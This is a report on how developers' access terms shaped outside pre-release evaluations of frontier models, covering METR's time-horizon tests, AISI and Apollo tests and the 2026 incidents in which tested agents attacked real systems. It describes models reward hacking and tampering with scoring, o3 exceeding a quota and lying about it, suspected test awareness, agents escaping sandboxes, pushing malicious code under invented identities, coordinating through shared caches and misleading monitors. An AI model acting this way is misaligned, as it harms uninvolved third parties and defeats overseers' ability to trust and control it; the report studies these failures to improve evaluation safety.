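The last objection is a reason to test more than one version. An evaluator can use an early version to find broken tasks and adapt the scaffold, then repeat the main tests on the final one. METR did part of this with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by looking for faulty tasks in an earlier version's failed runs. In the example, the final tests would take three days with 60 parallel sessions if the preparation were already done. Early access and a high rate limit at the end could therefore replace much of a long testing period on the finished model. The developer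 would have to freeze that model a few days before launch, and a late bug like the one in November 2025 would still disrupt the schedule.

Early testing also helps because some of METR's main concerns, such as AI systems that speed up AI research or evade shutdown, can arise inside a company before it releases anything. By the last week before launch, it may be too late to test for these risks before they arise.

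External evaluations take up the developer's staff time, but some of this is avoidable. OpenAI took five days to answer the most critical parts of METR's questionnaire about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which was half the time between METR's first access and its preliminary report. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using shared standards, so that developers and evaluators spend less time negotiating terms.

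Evaluators can also keep testing a model after its release. According to miclchen, outside testing of GPT-4o ran from early March to late June 2024, ending about six weeks after the launch. US AISI and UK AISI recommend monitoring how a model performs once people are using it. A developer can respond to later results by tightening safeguards or restricting access, but these results come too late to inform the release decision, and the developer can't undo the release of a model whose weights anyone can download.

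A short window matters more when the model is closer to a dangerous level of ability. METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max rose to only about 5 hours 15 minutes when METR counted reward hacks as successes and removed the faulty tasks. METR considered even a 20-hour horizon too low for the catastrophic risks it was assessing, so another week of testing would probably not have changed its conclusion. By June 2026 that margin had largely gone. The upper end of METR's 95% interval for GPT-5.6 Sol was 40 hours even with cheating counted as failure, and METR had to rely partly on OpenAI's benchmark results and the long-term trend to judge the model.

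More days with GPT-5.6 Sol might have helped METR reword tasks that invited cheating and run them again. Extra time would not have fixed the lack of harder tasks in METR's suite, which an evaluator can write before access begins. METR also warns that future models may learn to hide misbehaviour from the developer's monitoring. It says that checking for this requires deep access to the company's internal systems, which more time with the model alone would not provide.

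## What developers granted in past evaluations and how it shaped the results

A developer decides how much time evaluators get, which version of a model they test, whether they can read its reasoning and how many free tokens they can use. The public record of such decisions goes back to early 2023, when METR, then a team at the Alignment Research Center, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release.

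### GPT-4 in 2023

METR wanted to know whether an agent built on GPT-4 could earn money, obtain computing power and keep copies of itself running without human help. OpenAI gave METR several early versions of the model but not the final one, and didn't let METR fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples). OpenAI acknowledged in GPT-4's system card that the final version had a longer context window and solved problems better, and that METR would have to test and fine-tune that version before anyone could judge it reliably.

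METR has since described this work as an informal pilot that lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation, and has said that it should not be called an audit. A confidentiality agreement covered the work, so METR had no right or duty to share its findings outside the company. Nobody formally expected the findings to influence the release.

A later experiment gives some idea of how testing an early version affected the result. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built four agents and gave each one attempt at 12 tasks. The easiest was to find a password on a computer, and one of the hardest was to obtain a consenting student's login details with a fake email. Two of the agents used GPT-4, one the early version and the other the launched version, in nearly the same scaffold, which could run commands, browse the web as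 text and hand subtasks to fresh copies of the model. The launched version completed a few more tasks than the early one. The paper's results table numbers the agents instead of naming them, but matching the failures it lists to the runs described in the text suggests that the early version completed one task and the launched version four.

With so few runs, this is weak evidence. The two versions differed on only three tasks, and if they were equally good, one of them would do better on all three a quarter of the time. The cause of the difference is also unclear. Kinniment and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's later fine-tuning improved the model, but the early version also had a smaller context window, about 6,000 words compared with roughly 24,000 for the launched version. In a simpler scaffold, without a browser or subtasks, the launched version apparently completed two tasks, so the scaffold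 may have mattered about as much as the version.

OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to refuse unethical requests, which interfered with a test of its abilities. When an agent refused, a human overseer replaced the refusal with a sentence in which the model agreed to make a plan, then let it continue. In one attempt at the fake email task, the agent refused ten times, in about 6% of its actions. A version without this training would have made the editing unnecessary.

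Better access would not have prevented every failure. One agent ended up trying the same thing repeatedly in more than half of the tasks it did not complete. A larger token budget would have allowed more repetitions, but Kinniment and colleagues thought that a different scaffold or some fine-tuning might break such loops.

### o1-preview and o3

METR had access to o1-preview for six days in September 2024. According to a METR researcher, a few days of work substantially improved the model's performance as an agent. Even so, METR found that neither o1-preview nor the smaller o1-mini exceeded the best public model it had already evaluated, though it could not confidently put an upper limit on either model's capabilities.

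The same researcher estimated, from experience with earlier models, that a little work could fix about half of the failures METR classed as spurious, meaning those not caused by a lack of ability. A few more days would therefore have helped, but many of these failures would have remained.

METR and the government institutes both tested a pre-release version of the full o1 model. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned that tests of an updated version might give different findings, and that their results should not be taken as a verdict on whether o1 was safe to release.

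When METR tested o3 and o4-mini in 2025, it again worked with earlier versions of the models, but OpenAI also shared some of its internal results and helped METR interpret its own findings. METR estimated time horizons of about 1 hour 30 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 15 minutes for o4-mini. It expected that more work on the scaffold would have raised the scores, but did not measure this.

A reader of METR's papers pointed out that in METR's comparison of o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 apparently had up to 16 million tokens per run and Claude only 2 million. A METR researcher replied that a higher limit would probably not have helped Claude, because the performance of agents of that period levelled off early, but added that the 2-million limit might be out of date.

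METR could detect some of o3's cheating from its actions. According to OpenAI, o3 tried to cheat in about 1% of all attempts. On one task, speeding up a calculation on a graphics chip, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts. In some of these it replaced the timer so that the program seemed to finish almost instantly. METR gave such runs a score of zero.

Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, is hard to detect because an agent that gives up on purpose looks like one that can't do the task. METR saw no sign of it in o3's output but noted that it would not necessarily show there. Detecting it reliably would probably require access to the model's internal reasoning.

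The same system card reports hacking tests by Pattern Labs, a security company. Neither o3 nor o4-mini solved any of the four hard challenges. Pattern Labs blamed this partly on poor judgement, since the model sometimes mistook a small setback for a serious failure and changed its whole strategy. OpenAI's summary gives neither the token budget nor the number of attempts, so a reader can't tell whether a longer run would have let the model recover.

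### OpenAI's written assurances

By the time METR tested GPT-5 in August 2025, it could read the model's reasoning. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about how it had trained and tested the model. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of the reasoning helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be sandbagging, and it exposed many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

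METR relied more on OpenAI's assurances in its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and then had to consider whether a better set-up would have produced a much higher figure. OpenAI stated that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities and knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's core results. It also said it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify these statements and assumed for its assessment that they were true.

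The word "drastically" doesn't rule out techniques that help moderately. If OpenAI had withheld one that doubled the time horizon, the result would have been about 5 hours 24 minutes, still within METR's 95% interval and far below the 20 hours that METR considered too low for catastrophic risk. But METR also wanted to cover the next six months of development, and its projected upper limit for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes. Doubling that gives almost 27 hours, more than METR's argument allowed for. The assurance therefore mattered much more for the forecast than for the model METR had tested.

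METR also found that raising the budget beyond 5 million tokens per run helped only a little. With OpenAI's Codex scaffold, METR estimated a time horizon of less than an hour, although the tasks were not exactly the same. An evaluator who ran this model only with the Codex baseline that OpenAI now asks for would have reported less than half the time horizon that METR found with its own scaffold.

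As a further check, METR gave the model two software projects that would each take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. The model failed all five attempts at each project, though three of the five used an early version. Five failures don't rule out a fairly high success rate, but GPT-5 had failed the same projects just as often, which is consistent with METR's view that the new model was only a modest improvement.

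OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning only through an endpoint that did not guarantee "zero data retention", so OpenAI could keep copies of the data that passed through it. Evaluators with private tasks have reason to be careful with such an endpoint, since a leaked task loses much of its value. METR examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning. Only 31 came from tasks in its time-horizon suite, and 11 of those used an early version of the model. The other 50 came from scenarios that test for harmful behaviour.

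An automated monitor checked 51 of these transcripts for sandbagging and flagged seven, all of which METR's staff judged to be false alarms. The monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging, so it could have missed some real ones. METR called its evidence about sandbagging weak and said it hoped to analyse the reasoning from all its main runs in future.

### GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol

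In METR's test of GPT-5.4, the treatment of reward hacking affected the result more than any known limit on access. The estimate fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers removed the successes that came from reward hacking. An evaluator without the staff or transcripts to check for this would have reported the higher figure. OpenAI describes this case but doesn't give the token budget or the scaffold.

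METR had projected an upper limit of 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026. The corrected estimate was well below that limit, and the uncorrected one was just below it. The comparison is rough because METR (2026) had meanwhile enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, 31 of which take a human at least 8 hours, up from 14.

For GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR received far more than it had for GPT-4. OpenAI supplied the final version, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up Codex and updated answers to METR's questions. METR still could not produce a robust estimate. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated in ReAct, and the result depended on how it scored those runs:

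| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

The figures are so far apart because they depend on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose an agent makes six attempts at a long task, cheats in four, solves it honestly in one and fails in one. Its success rate is 17% if cheating counts as failure, 83% if it counts as success and 50% if the evaluator excludes those four attempts. If the agent cheats in all six, excluding them removes the task altogether. METR lost all its data on several informative long tasks in this way, which is why the upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work.

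None of the three ways to score runs in which the agent cheated is quite right. Counting them as failures assumes that the agent could not have solved the tasks honestly, which nobody knows. Leaving them out assumes that it would have done about as well in them as in its honest runs, which is doubtful if it cheats mostly on hard tasks. Counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

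Counting reward hacks as successes multiplied the estimate by about 1.4 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, about 2 for GPT-5.4 and at least 24 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These multipliers don't measure how often each model cheated, because a few runs can change the estimate greatly when a model solves most of the longest tasks in a suite.

METR thinks that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks can also influence how often a model cheats, but it did not measure this for Sol. Access to the raw reasoning could also affect the number of cheating cases found, since an evaluator who can read a model's plans will probably recognise more of its cheating. If so, part of the difference between Sol and earlier models may come from better detection.

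METR concluded from OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. Information from OpenAI supported this conclusion more than METR's own measurement did. A larger token budget would not have settled the matter.

METR also found the misbehaviour somewhat reassuring. OpenAI had avoided training against the model's written reasoning, which reduces the pressure on the model to hide its intentions, and had told METR about incidents inside the company. METR argued that, since it and OpenAI had caught fairly open cheating and concealment, they would probably have caught something worse. But the incidents included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence, and METR warned that a future model with a cleaner record might just be better at avoiding detection.

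### Tests by AISI and Apollo Research

AISI tested GPT-5.5 on 95 short hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives GPT-5.5's average success rate on the expert tasks as 71.4%, compared with 68.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. The gap between the first two is too small to say much about which is better, particularly as Mythos Preview did better in the simulated network attack.

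The results for that attack also depend on when AISI reported them. Digital Watch says GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts, while AISI's later figure is 3 of 10. Mythos Preview's 6 successes in 10 attempts came from a later version of the model, so an evaluator with access to only the first version might have reported a different result.

According to OpenAI, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59% in AISI's tests on these simulated networks, and performance was still rising at the higher budget. AISI could find this out only because it had enough tokens to run the tests at both budgets.

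AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards with harmful requests that OpenAI supplied, and found a way around the safeguards for all of them. Using the developer's requests saves the evaluator time and makes it clear which requests the safeguards should block, but the result is weaker evidence about requests that OpenAI did not think of.

In September 2026, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software the target relies on. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rate as 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had a pre-release version with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off. This setup suits testing what the model tends to do, but the figure doesn't measure how often the public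 version would complete such an attack with its filters on.

Evaluators have also changed their own precautions since the 2026 incidents in which tested agents reached real systems. On 1 October, UK AISI described new security measures for its tests and said that some of the work was unfinished.

Apollo Research's sandbagging test of GPT-5.5 best shows what access to a model's reasoning can add to an evaluation. Apollo put the model in a situation where high scores might lead its developer to remove its abilities or block its release. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on two versions of the test and 99.6% on a third. But in 52% of these samples, its reasoning contained at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none of the comparison samples. The experiment can't show whether the model answered honestly because it is honest or because it recognised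 the test.

Apollo's test of o3 a year earlier had to rely more on what the model did and said. In one case, Apollo gave the agent 100 computing credits, too few for its task, and told it not to change the quota. The agent raised the quota to 500 and later told an administrator that it had stayed within the original limit. Evaluators can check a lie like this against the logs, but they can't do the same for a suspicion that the model never mentions in its answers.

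### The conditions compared

The entries below on GPT-4, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol come mainly from METR's own reports. The entries on other tests come from shorter summaries, many by OpenAI, which leave out much of the testing configuration.

| Evaluation | Model version | Scaffold and tools | Tokens per run | Reasoning traces | Who paid for tokens | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
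| GPT-4, METR, 2023 | Early versions, no fine-tuning | METR's own, with shell and text browser | Not stated | Only what the agent wrote out | Developers gave credits | Measured later: launched version did a few more tasks |
| o3, METR, 2025 | Earlier versions | Simple scaffolds | Reportedly 16 million | Not stated | Developer, share not stated | Suspected: more scaffold work would raise the score |
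| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR, 2025 | Early, then final | METR's own; Codex also tried | 32 million | 81 transcripts | Developer, share not stated | Measured: little gain beyond 5 million tokens |
| GPT-5.4, METR, 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Developer, share not stated | Measured: about 13 hours fell to 6 without reward hacks |
| GPT-5.5, AISI, 2026 | Not stated | Simulated networks, tools not stated | Up to 100 million | Not stated | Not stated | Measured: no completed network attack below 30 million tokens |
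| GPT-5.5, Apollo, 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Yes | Not stated | Scores unchanged, but traces made them harder to interpret |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, METR, 2026 | Final and "railfree" | ReAct; Codex guide supplied | Not stated | Yes, raw | Developer, share not stated | Measured: 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on cheating |
| GPT-6 Astra, AISI, 2026 | Pre-release, hacking filters off | Simulation, tools not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

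Most of the measured effects are of things an evaluator can vary without asking the developer, such as the token budget or how cheating is scored. The effect of not having the final model or its reasoning traces is much harder to measure, because the evaluator would need the access that the developer withheld. GPT-4 is the exception, but the comparison became possible only after OpenAI released the model.

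Nearly all the suspected effects would raise measured performance. METR expected o3 to do better with more work on the scaffold and could not rule out the same for o1-preview. Such gains are plausible, and o1-preview had improved within days, but when METR later tried two other scaffolds with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, both seemed to do worse.

Some problems would have remained whatever terms developers had granted, including the limited range of METR's task suite. METR estimated a lower bound on the longest time horizon the suite could measure in 2025 by imagining an agent that matched the best tested agent on each task. That agent's horizon would have been about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks, though METR warned that picking the luckiest agent for each task biases the figure upwards. METR has since added long tasks, but an estimate of 270 hours for Sol is still far outside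 the range it considers reliable.

### Who pays and who approves the report

METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and other companies have given it access and tokens. METR says this about its work in general and doesn't break it down by model. Its usual 1,000 or so runs would use up to 32 billion tokens at the limit it set for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In 2024, Google paid the outside groups evaluating Gemini 1.5 Pro for their time and let them turn the safety filters down or off.

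None of these evaluators identifies a result that changed because a developer paid for the tokens. Depending on that funding could still influence which tests an evaluator attempts, how large a budget it requests or how sharply it words a criticism, and the score would not show these effects.

METR's list of evaluation reports had 15 entries by late September 2026. Twelve describe partnerships with developers, and the other three, done without company involvement, cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen. For the leading American models, the list therefore includes only evaluations the developer agreed to cooperate with. Evaluations that a developer refused, or that an evaluator declined over poor terms, don't appear on it.

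OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR says both sides informally understood this as a check for confidential information, and that METR changed no conclusions or tone as a result. METR could publish anything based only on public information, but OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on nonpublic information. METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

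That right covered an important part of the Sol report. METR's own measurement was inconclusive, and its judgement of the risk drew on benchmark scores and internal incidents that OpenAI had shared. If that information had led METR to the opposite conclusion, OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing it. There is no sign that OpenAI has ever done this, but the public might not find out if it had. METR's position is still better than in 2023, when it had no right to disclose its findings at all. It defends some review as reasonable because developers need to protect technical secrets.

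## Internet access and the 2026 testing incidents

Evaluators have usually decided whether the agent in an external test can reach the internet, though developers set many of the test's other terms. In 2026, agents in tests by UK AISI and Irregular attacked people and companies unconnected to the tests. AISI had given its agents live internet access on purpose, while Irregular had left a connection open by mistake.

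### What access adds and what it costs

Agents often need software that the evaluator didn't think to install. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute wanted its agents to be able to download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts more weight on realism, arguing that attackers use the internet, so a test without it can miss what they could do with the model. For agents that book travel or do research, using live websites may be the ability being tested.

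Neither account compares scores on the same task with and without live access, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

The most obvious threat to validity is that the agent may find the answers online. ComplexDiscovery describes a test of the open-weight model Kimi by Frontier Security, an American firm, using AISI's benchmark software. Instead of solving the task, the model downloaded the benchmark's files from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and read the answer key. Frontier had not given the model open internet access, but a list of approved sites, meant for maintaining software packages, left GitHub reachable.

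Live internet access can also lower a score. If an agent uses half its token budget on an outside route and then hits the cap while trying the intended one, the failure is weak evidence that it couldn't do the task.

### AISI's tests in July 2026

To compare an existing simulated network with a new one, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times, with internet access on and the developers' hacking filters off. Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

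In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says several attempts came close to succeeding and that human vigilance stopped them rather than any technical barrier.

On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped every run within about an hour. By then the activity had been going on for up to three days, because nobody had set up live monitoring of the evaluation.

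According to OpenAI (2026), the prompt listed the networks that agents could attack and several systems that they could not, but it didn't specify what they were allowed to do on the open internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within its scope. That belief can't fully explain why agents went out of bounds, since they also did so in runs where they had everything they needed.

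Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), while the other five models took none in 44 runs. These percentages are not reliable estimates of how often each model takes such actions, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol used a login credential that another developer's agent had left in public. A single agent also took most of the 19 actions during one long effort.

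The case shows that a current model with open internet access and no filters can target strangers without anyone asking it to. AISI says it doesn't yet know how often the model would do so on another task.

### Irregular's tests for several developers

Irregular tests unreleased models for their developers. It typically runs thousands of simulations and has 48 to 72 hours to deliver the results. In the affected tests, the prompts told agents that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In OpenAI's internal test in July, by contrast, agents broke out of an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied their packages, then attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

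In one of Irregular's scenarios, the agent played a malicious employee at a fictional company. The company's name matched a real web domain, and some agents attacked the domain's owner. The Record lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as having disclosed attacks by their models during Irregular's tests. Google made a similar disclosure in September. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes press reports that Gemini broke into three companies in May and stopped each time after determining that the company was real. Google had known since July and confirmed the cases only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them.

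Anthropic has published the fullest account. After OpenAI disclosed an incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which its models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents across six runs. In August, the company found transcripts that its search had missed, which included a fourth incident from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as serious.

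| Model | Runs | Outcome | Reaction to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | 1 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Not yet studied in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took credentials and user data from a real company and deleted records | Accepted that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
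| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into one company's application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

The two companies that Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July had not noticed anything.

Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 are about 1 in 23,500. Irregular reports a rate of fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, and AISI's figure is about 1 in 12. These rates are hardly comparable, because AISI's runs all had open access and a hard task, whereas Anthropic counted every run in which access was possible, including runs where the agent may have had no reason to look beyond its target. Calculating a useful rate would require the number of runs in which the connection was open and the intended route was blocked, which neither Anthropic nor Irregular gives.

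The number of incidents is uncertain. Irregular traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its first three incidents, all in environments from Irregular. The Record criticised Irregular for not stating the total number of incidents.

### Whether the agents knew

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to faulty operations. The prompts had stated that everything was simulated, and the models had apparently believed it. In September, Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

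Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run, with edited evidence. When they made it clearer that the environment was not a simulation, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model had stopped by itself in the real incident but continued in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

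AISI has since examined the GitHub case in the same way. According to Kumari (*Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*), the institute reported in October that Mythos 5 kept attempting attacks after repeatedly receiving information that its targets were real people with no part in the test.

Evaluators therefore can't count on an agent to notice that it has left the exercise, or to stop if it does notice. Clear limits still help with some models. Opus 4.7, for example, went ahead with its attack much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

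### Network designs compared

Evaluators have several options between a sealed sandbox and the open internet.

| Design | What it can still measure | Main weakness | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network | Work on local targets with installed tools | A missing tool or manual can cause a failure | Evaluator, whose score may be too low |
| Mirrored software repositories | The same, plus finding and installing software | The mirror may be incomplete or have security flaws | Mostly the evaluator; outsiders if the mirror fails |
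| Simulated internet | Searching, deceiving people and attacking suppliers, all with fake targets | Agents may notice, and realism takes work | Evaluator, and anyone who relies on a misleading result |
| Approved list of live sites | Use of those sites as they are | Listed sites may hold answers or accept harmful posts | Evaluator and the listed sites' users |
| Live access under human watch | Nearly everything a user or attacker does online | The watcher may miss an action or react too late | Anyone the agent can reach |

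Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened in properly isolated environments. But both Anthropic and Irregular thought the environments involved were isolated. An evaluator who chooses to run without network access has to test from inside the sandbox, before each evaluation, that nothing outside can be reached.

A mirror is a local copy of the public collections from which programmers install software. It would have met AISI's need for downloadable tools without letting agents write to anyone. Freezing the copy at a fixed date also keeps out solutions published later. The mirror needs protection, though, because agents could get out through a server that fetches new packages from outside. They can also misuse a shared mirror. Matthew Green, quoted by Willison, describes agents in separate sandboxes leaving instructions for each other in a shared package cache, which changed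 what the recipients did.

How well an approved list of sites works depends on what each site allows. GitHub, for example, supplies tools, but it also hosts the answers to some benchmarks and lets anyone with an account post code and messages. The list in Frontier's test let Kimi reach the answer key, and a similar list in AISI's test would not have blocked access to the targeted project. Evaluators can allow downloads but block uploads and new accounts, which would better protect the site's users but would not hide an answer key.

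Human monitoring is difficult because the runs are long. Anthropic's four incidents occurred in runs of 10 to 34 hours, and problems in Irregular's tests usually began after hundreds of turns. In the earlier example of 355 runs at 12 hours each, assigning one person to each run would take 4,260 person-hours. Someone who could follow ten runs at once would still need 426 hours, or more than ten working weeks.

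Software therefore has to do most of the monitoring, but nearly everything an agent does in a hacking test looks suspicious. Suppose one run in 10,000 goes out of bounds and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The evaluator would get about 100 false alarms for each real one. Reading all those transcripts would take days, but stopping the flagged runs automatically would interrupt only about 1% of the test. The evaluator should then record those runs as unfinished, because counting them as failures could penalise the most resourceful agents.

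A monitor's performance also depends on what it reads. Anthropic tried several monitors on its first three incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that reviewed the model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the reasoning that nothing was real. Anthropic already knew about these incidents, so the results are weaker evidence of how the monitors would handle a new kind of misbehaviour.

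### What a simulation can reveal

The main advantage of a simulated internet is that evaluators can measure attacks without harming real projects. In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, and no real project received malicious code.

The July tests on the live internet could not have supported that comparison. One run in 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol gives a 95% interval from about 0.1% to 15%, even if we ignore the contact between runs. In a simulation, the evaluator can reset everything between runs and repeat the test as often as the budget allows.

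The weakness of a simulation is that the agent may recognize it as one. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 package incident as a simulation, in which Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%, and only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Their rate against real systems could be lower if they would avoid causing real harm, or higher if they behaved well in some runs because they suspected a test.

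The same doubt applies to the apparent improvement from one model to the next. In its October analysis of the GitHub case, Anthropic replayed the run from one point in the transcript. Kumari reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays and three other models in 0% to 13%. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree over whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise that they are being evaluated.

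Replays are also limited because each one starts from a history that Mythos 5 produced. The results show what the other models do in that position, but not how often they would reach it on their own.

A simulation also includes only what its builders thought of. Anthropic saw no sign of misalignment this severe in its pre-release tests. It had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and could not be solved within the exercise's scope. It could build such a test only after learning from the real incidents what to look for.

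### Changes in testing practice

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its review turned up the first suspicious transcripts. Internal tests resumed after a brief pause, and by 31 August external tests of unreleased models were running again under new conditions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets these out for every organisation that tests such models with reduced hacking safeguards:

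- The sandbox has no internet access by default, and its only outside connection goes to the model itself.
- Before a run, the evaluator has the model try to escape, under close supervision, and confirms that the task is solvable.
- The prompt states the permitted targets and actions, and words limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" replaces the claim that there is no access.
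- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, ends any run that leaves its scope and alerts a person.

Most of these conditions address a specific fault in the July cases, but they also move some control from the evaluator to the developer. If an outside evaluator now wants live internet access for an unreleased Anthropic model, it and Anthropic must work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds. This preparation takes time, and an evaluator with 48 to 72 hours has little of it.

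AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each evaluation. It already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations and is now adding them to its simulated networks. It is also adding live monitoring and checks that tasks can be solved by the intended route, and is searching its past evaluations for similar behaviour.

Irregular disabled the affected evaluation, expanded its manual review of what models do, and set up an internal team to challenge its security assumptions. It wants to check fictional names against real domains before every run, because someone can register a matching domain after the evaluator builds the test. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* notes that the company gave few details of how it fixed the original fault. A white paper on safer testing is to follow.

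OpenAI promised in August to review how it handles requests from outside evaluators for internet access or lowered safeguards. METR (2026) made an initial scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. In September, METR agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents independently, with access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. AISI also plans to have METR conduct a review.

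Evaluators may now find it harder to get access to models. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported after the incidents that Anthropic had withheld its newest model from the UK's pre-release tests. If developers come to see outside testing as a liability, evaluators could lose access to models as well as to the internet.

### Is live access ever justified?

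Supporters of testing agents with live internet access argue that people with bad intentions will use the released model online, with real search engines and real targets. A sealed test may therefore lead a developer to release a model with too few safeguards. A simulated internet is always smaller than the real one. They can also point to the incidents, which exposed behaviour that Anthropic's simulations had missed.

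The organisations found the behaviour through security monitoring and reviews of past runs, in some cases months after it happened. Anthropic has since reproduced much of it in simulations, so better-designed simulations might have found it first.

The strongest argument against live access is that the people who bear the risk never agreed to it. An open-source maintainer gains nothing directly from a capability test and doesn't know it is happening. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets, given that AISI had disabled the filters and left the network open. AISI needed downloadable tools, which a mirror could have supplied. Nobody has shown how much accuracy a test loses without the live internet.

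For hacking tests with the filters off, the evidence favours combining a mirror with a simulated internet. Evaluators who need a real target could ask its owner for permission, as security testers usually do, and block every other destination. The trade-off is different for an agent that only reads public web pages with its normal safeguards on, because the more likely problem is a leaked answer.

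Anthropic's exception for live internet access depends on being able to reliably detect and stop a bad run. Mythos 5's reasoning has already misled one of the company's monitors, so evaluators should have to show that they can do this on incidents the monitor's designers have not seen.

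## Rules and proposals for minimum testing conditions

Anthropic's conditions for outside tests apply only to its own unreleased models, and Anthropic can change them at any time. An evaluator who gets only three days with another developer's model, or a rate limit too low for long runs, needs a more general rule to appeal to.

### What the EU's code asks developers to provide

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes how they can meet these duties. A developer that signs it agrees to give evaluators, both its own and outside ones:

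- enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, with "at least 20 business days" as an appropriate period for most of them
- a compute budget that allows for "sufficiently long model evaluation runs, parallel execution, and re-runs"
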